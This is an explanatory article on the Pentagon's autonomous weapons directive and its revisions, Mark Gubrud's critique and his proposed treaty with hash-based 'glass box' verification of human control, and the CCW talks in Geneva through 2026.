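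They also pointed to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on the noise of a ship's propellers. They argued that if such weapons are autonomous, militaries have had autonomous weapons for generations, and the whole discussion is "a lot of fuss for nothing".

Gubrud answered that the new wording clarified very little. He argued that even the robot assassin in *The Terminator* might count as semi-autonomous if a human only had to name its target. He also saw nothing mysterious in saying that machines decide, since engineers routinely build them to choose between options under uncertainty. On the torpedo, he replied that "the fuss is not about the past, it is about the future", and that the anti-ship missile gave a glimpse of where the technology was going.

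He was right about the word, but that does not settle the dispute. Scharre and Horowitz could agree that a missile makes decisions and still hold that the human's choice of target matters more, because it identifies who is responsible for the attack. The two approaches classify some common weapons differently:

| Weapon | Pentagon's definitions | Gubrud's operational definition |
|---|---|---|
| Robot gun that finds and ranks targets, then waits for approval | Semi-autonomous | Nearly autonomous |
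| Homing missile sent to attack one particular ship | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone that hunts for any enemy radar of a listed type | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles under human supervision | Autonomous, exempt from senior review | Autonomous |

The Pentagon's approach is poorly suited to gradual change. It puts the Wren in the same category as a missile that sorts through a fleet, if someone chose the target beforehand. Engineers can therefore hand over one judgment after another to a weapon without it ever being classified as autonomous. The category also depends on the operator's intent. The same missile might be semi-autonomous when launched to sink a particular ship and autonomous when launched to sink any warship it finds, and a foreign inspector could not tell the difference by examining it.

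Gubrud's test is easier to apply, since it depends on whether the weapon needs another human signal. But it is too broad because, taken literally, it covers a rifle bullet, which completes its attack without further human action. To exclude the bullet, he needs the Pentagon's requirement that the weapon select its target.

Gubrud's test also groups a missile sent after one warship with a machine sent to destroy any tank in a valley, though he thought the second was worse. He wanted the anti-ship missile banned but would consider a treaty that allowed it under strict limits. He would never permit a weapon to seek a general class of targets. This distinction is close to the one Scharre and Horowitz were defending, and Gubrud had to reintroduce it in his treaty rules.

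### How the directive worked in practice

Nine years after Gubrud's article, senior officers were still misreading the policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an army colonel who worked on defences against drones as saying in 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorize each engagement at some point. A four-star general said much the same about lethal attacks on people. CSIS confirmed that neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a rule.

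That supports Gubrud's reading of the text, but it counts against the phrase "full speed ahead" in his title, because officers who believed that the Pentagon had forbidden autonomous weapons were unlikely to be pursuing them at full speed. The colonel thought he lacked the authority for a type of autonomy that the directive had expressly exempted from senior review.

CSIS also reported that no part of the Pentagon had tried to take a weapon through the review, and took this as evidence of how demanding the review was. But in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said that no weapon "has been required to undergo" it. If so, every weapon that reached that stage fitted one of the exemptions, as Gubrud had feared. The absence of reviews is consistent with either explanation, and outsiders have little means of choosing between them. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09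 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### The 2023 revision

The Pentagon replaced the directive on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense quoted an unnamed official who called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". The new version kept the main definitions and the undefined phrase about human judgment. But it resolved one of Gubrud's questions by defining a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla of ships or formation of tanks, rather than a general class of targets or a particular model of tank.

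In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) considered this the most significant clarification in the new text. In 2013 Gubrud had asked how the Pentagon would classify a missile like the cancelled LOCAAS. Such a missile now clearly counts as autonomous. So does the Israeli Harpy, a drone that can circle for up to nine hours and attack a radar when it detects one that matches its library. But a missile sent after one ship is still semi-autonomous, and the new definition does not limit how much of the judgment needed to find that ship may be left to the missile.

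Some of the other changes tightened the policy. Weapons with an autonomous mode now need senior review even if they also have a semi-autonomous one, unless another exemption applies. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets can require a new review. Attacks must now stay within the area commanders intend, as well as the duration. Officials must also record why a weapon is exempt, which Scharre thought would make it harder for weapons to go unexamined.

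The Pentagon also loosened other parts of the policy. Supervised weapons may now defend uncrewed vehicles without senior review, and they no longer have to be in the same place as the people they protect. Scharre notes that under the old rule, someone nearby could physically shut down a malfunctioning weapon. Any one of the officials involved in the reviews can now request the urgent waiver, whereas the old text named all three. The new waiver clause also omits the old exception that kept legal review from being waived, although other Pentagon rules require legal reviews of weapons.

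Human Rights Watch criticized the revision for keeping the waiver and for failing to explain what level of human judgment is appropriate. It noted that testing no longer had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, only to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. The Pentagon had also deleted several references to "control". An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Gubrud considers the difference important because a commander can exercise judgment in launching a weapon but have no control over it afterwards.

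### The order for another revision

President Trump ordered a further update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue the update and required a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The memorandum calls for adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. How strict this requirement is depends on when correction must be possible. Nobody can correct a missile that is out of contact on its final approach, but engineers can correct the software before the next launch.

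The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons might be critical to national defence but that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to power them. The researchers add that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any such AI in an autonomous weapon.

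Recent evidence gives some support to Gubrud's doubt that written safeguards would be enough. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office asked officials on ten Pentagon AI projects about guidelines from 2021. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and includes surveillance and planning tools as well as targeting systems. The guidelines were also only a memo, whereas the directive makes monitoring a condition of approval for the autonomous weapons that need senior review.

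The definitions are also still disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them rather than starting again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes the larger change of treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the Pentagon closer to Gubrud's concern about nearly autonomous weapons.

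## The proposed treaty and the Geneva talks

Gubrud began designing the treaty he wanted a year before diplomats first met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, May 2013) outlined an agreement that would ban the weapons and let inspectors check, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it. It was ICRAC's second working paper, and other members contributed ideas and criticism.

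### What the convention would require

Countries that joined would promise not to develop, test, produce, stockpile, deploy, transfer or use any weapon that could select and engage targets autonomously. Whenever a robotic weapon used force, lethal or not, an accountable human would have to select the target and decide to attack it. Each country would pass laws to punish violations, and soldiers and ordinary citizens would have a duty to refuse to take part and to report what they knew. A new international organization would carry out inspections and inquiries.

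Gubrud and Altmann gave the commander and the operator separate duties, though one person could be both. The commander must make the judgments of distinction and proportionality that humanitarian law requires, and must hold fire if the information isn't good enough. The operator must control the weapon firmly enough that an unintended attack is nearly impossible, and must refuse to use a weapon that doesn't allow this. Neither may blame the equipment if an attack goes wrong.

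The Pentagon's directive had left target selection vague. Gubrud and Altmann suggested requiring the operator to select a target with an unmistakable action, if there was any ambiguity, and to start the attack with another. They thought the treaty might prohibit control through a brain-computer interface, where a passing decision could count as a command.

The commander has to reach a judgment "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, this duty would rule out many modern sensors, because software turns radar echoes and infrared signals into a picture before anyone sees them. Negotiators would have to decide how much processing to accept, and armed forces that already use AI to find possible targets would resist a tight limit.

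The convention would make a narrow exception for automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells, if they protect an occupied place or vehicle and never attack people. A person would have to supervise them and have as much time and information as possible to stop a mistaken attack. If there was time for a human decision, the system would have to wait for one until safety required it to fire.

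By 2015 Gubrud also wanted to limit the range of these defences and forbid them to return fire autonomously. A ship's gun could then destroy an approaching missile but could not by itself attack the ship that fired the missile. This would remove one way two automated fleets might start a battle by accident.

### Checking for human control

A remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one can be physically identical. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that converting one into the other could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". To rule this out in advance, inspectors would have to read the weapon's code, which no military is likely to allow, and the owner could load a different version once they left. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to verify. But Altmann writes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that around 40 countries have armed drones, and he does not expect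 them to give these up.

The two physicists therefore proposed looking for evidence of human control after an attack. During the first Geneva meeting, Gubrud wrote a post with Altmann, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), which presented this as the answer to diplomats who were starting to say that a ban could not be verified. He acknowledged that few people had noticed the working paper.

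The scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single bit produces a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code, so a country can give inspectors the hash of a secret recording without revealing what is in it. If the country later hands over the recording, the inspectors can calculate its hash, and if the two hashes match, they know that nobody has altered the recording since.

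An attack would leave evidence in these steps:

1. The operator and commander unlock the console with personal keys that identify them. The console records what the operator sees, the commands it receives, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
2. When the operator orders an attack, the console calculates a hash of the part of the record leading up to the command. A tamper-proof device stores this hash with the exact time. Gubrud and Altmann called the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open for everyone to examine.
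3. Another glass box, on the weapon, logs the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its code to this box over the radio link, which provides evidence that the console and the weapon were in contact.
4. Inspectors visit periodically to check the boxes and collect the codes. The country keeps the full records.
5. If someone alleges that the weapon acted alone, the inspectors request the records of that attack, recalculate the hashes and compare the times.

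In an invented example, an armed drone is circling above a road. At 10:42:05 its operator marks a truck on the screen, and at 10:42:11 presses the fire button. The console's glass box stores the time of the button press and a hash of the last thirty seconds of the recording, 7f3a (a real hash would be much longer). The drone's box logs a missile launch at 10:42:12 and the arrival of the hash at 10:42:13. Inspectors collect the hashes a month later.

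The following winter, another country claims that the drone chose the truck by itself. The owner hands over the recording, and the inspectors calculate its hash and get 7f3a again. They now know that this is the recording the console made at the time, and that the command came a second before the launch. The hashes would not match if the owner had edited the video. If the drone had logged its launch at 10:42:09, the command could not have caused it. Because the interval is so short, the clocks in the two boxes would have to agree to well within a second.

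A recording with a matching hash could still be deceptive. A country might feed staged images to the console, or have software issue the command while someone pretends on camera to operate the controls. Gubrud and Altmann admitted that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command.

An operator who approves everything the machine suggests would also leave perfect records. Inspectors might notice forty approvals in two minutes, but they would need a rule about how much time and thought an attack requires to call that a violation.

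The scheme also cannot reveal a hidden autonomous mode until the weapon uses it. The weapon's glass box should then show a launch without an earlier command. An unregistered weapon would have no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann hoped to catch such cases through intelligence gathering, because a powerful autonomous force would need large-scale testing that is hard to conceal. But developers can do some of this testing in simulation, where satellites can't detect it.

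These gaps matter most in a war between major powers. A government that expects a hidden mode to win the war has little reason to fear an inquiry months later. In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann considered their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and "nonstrategic military targets", but said that strategic weapons might need something stronger. A year later Gubrud wrote more confidently that the measures should deter any member state from cheating. The earlier judgment is more convincing, and it means the measures may be inadequate for what he fears most, a clash between two large automated forces.

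Altmann developed the scheme further in 2024. A drone that destroys itself in its attack cannot return with a glass box, so it would send its data to the control station beforehand, and the station would calculate both hashes. Inspectors would wait until the records no longer had military value, which he thought would take months but probably not much more than a year. They would then examine some attacks chosen at random and others that looked suspicious, such as one in which a swarm split into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control.

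Altmann was responding to, among others, an American commission on AI and national security that had called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". He expects the additional cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, and he sees political will as the main problem. But the system is still a concept, and he acknowledges that researchers need to study how countries might cheat and to test the equipment, first in simulations and then in hardware.

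Radio jamming is another difficulty. If an enemy jams the link to a self-destructing drone, neither the operator's command nor the drone's evidence gets through. Under the treaty the drone then could not attack, so armies that face heavy jamming have a strong reason to want autonomy.

### Drawing the treaty's line

The 2013 working paper proposed calling a weapon autonomous if it performs any step of an attack by itself, such as identifying or prioritizing targets, and fully autonomous if it performs all of them. Gubrud and Altmann would have excluded simple devices like mines, proximity fuses and heat-seeking missiles as merely "automatic". By 2015, Gubrud had adopted an operational definition under which many of these devices were autonomous weapons, but the treaty would not ban them.

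The easiest way to do this would be to exempt everything already in service, a rule Gubrud compared to "No guns allowed, except for antiques". He preferred a list that described and limited each permitted class of weapon. Other treaties could cover landmines and missiles that steer themselves to map coordinates. No autonomous weapon would be allowed to set priorities among targets according to the situation, because he feared that machines with this power would develop from robotic soldiers into robotic generals.

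For weapons that stop just short of autonomy, Gubrud suggested that a person should have to act whenever there is a choice between targets or a question of whether a sensor reading comes from the chosen target. A missile that searches for a ship while out of contact could not meet this requirement.

With a list, negotiators have to agree on every exemption rather than on what autonomy is, and each government will want an exemption for the weapons it is about to build. Gubrud expected this kind of bargaining and thought it better than decades of argument over the definition of autonomy.

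Gubrud returned to the definition in 2018 with a paper for the UN's expert group, "The Ottawa Definition of Landmines as a Start to Defining LAWS". (LAWS is the UN's term for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, includes the paper in its collection *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The paper is his last known contribution to the talks.

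The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". In its guide to the treaty, the ICRC contrasts these mines, which the victim sets off, with most other weapons, which someone has to aim and fire.

The definition of a mine can be extended to autonomous weapons by replacing "explode" with "attack" and the person with any target. A weapon would then be autonomous if it was designed to attack in response to something its sensors detect, without waiting for an operator's command. Gubrud's own version may differ, but this one fits his earlier view that mines are an old kind of lethal robot. A drone that fires when its camera recognizes a tank would count, unlike one that waits for someone to press a button.

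This approach is attractive because governments have already accepted such a definition for a device that may not even contain a computer, and because nobody has to settle how intelligent or independent a machine must be. Negotiators would still need the list of exclusions, since a heat-seeking missile also responds to what it detects. Gubrud also wanted rules for attacks on tanks and ships, so negotiators would have to go well beyond the Ottawa treaty, which does not cover mines meant for vehicles.

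### Gubrud in Geneva

A diagram Gubrud drew of the verification scheme appeared in a 2014 presentation to the UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. The CCW countries held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016. At the April 2015 meeting, which 118 countries were due to attend, he read ICRAC's opening statement and blogged for The New Atlantis (2015), an American magazine about technology and society. He had asked the chair of the previous year's meeting whether the word "lethal" excluded robots armed with Tasers, or weapons that attack only vehicles and buildings, and the chair assured him that it did not.

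In his opening report for the magazine, Gubrud called the American, Russian and Chinese statements of 2014 bland, but one Chinese objection interested him. The United States wanted the talks to concentrate on how countries review the legality of new weapons, and the Chinese delegation answered that this would exclude countries with no autonomous weapons to review. Gubrud saw this as a possible sign that China would support arms control, although he noted that it was building its own military drones and robots. He asked why the United States, with only a narrow technical lead, wasn't at least saying that it would prefer a treaty.

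In 2016 the CCW countries set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that lobbies for a ban, counted 84 countries at the group's April 2018 meeting (Wareham 2018, *Report on Activities*). The delegates spent two days on how to define the weapons, and *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (Pytlak 2018) summarizes their positions. China listed five characteristics, including that the weapon is totally autonomous, cannot be stopped and can evolve by itself. France and Britain said that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Russia wanted to leave out existing highly automated systems. It also opposed a definition based only on selecting and engaging targets, because that might suggest that only humans can do these things.

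The Chinese definition would exclude any weapon with an off switch, so a treaty based on it would ban almost nothing that an army might want. Gubrud favored a very broad definition. The ICRC also took a broad view, telling the meeting that a weapon did not have to be technologically sophisticated to count as autonomous and that some existing weapons already were. ICRAC supported the ICRC's definition and urged states to focus on human control.

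### Why there is still no treaty

The CCW countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding treaty, but the others did not agree. Russia then insisted on cutting the group's 2019 meetings from ten days to seven, according to SIPRI. That year the group mainly produced a set of non-binding guiding principles.

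In 2023 the CCW countries gave the talks a more definite aim when they asked the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus. By March 2026, ThePrint reported, the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The phrase combines the Pentagon's preferred word, "judgment," with Gubrud's, "control." It is still much weaker than his rule that a person must decide on each attack, because governments could disagree about what is appropriate in a given context.

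The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a UN preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the CCW) in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed extending the deadline to 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

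The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which held that existing humanitarian law covers the weapons. The campaign had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

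The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief praised the agreement but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

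Altmann thought in 2024 that a preventive ban on autonomous weapons was still possible because no weapon that searches an area for targets was yet in established use, although early models might have been used in Libya and Ukraine. The Harpy, which hunts for radars, is an exception to his claim about established use. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. Activists quoted by ABC News say they have been used only in selected cases so far. A treaty that came into force after these weapons had spread would require armies to give up weapons they had come to depend on.

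Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as the opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. By September 2024, 164 states had ratified the landmine treaty, according to Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Anti-personnel landmines*, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still stigmatize them and restrain its members. It would do much less to prevent the arms race that Gubrud fears, since the countries most likely to take part in that race would be outside the treaty. Members might also leave. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.
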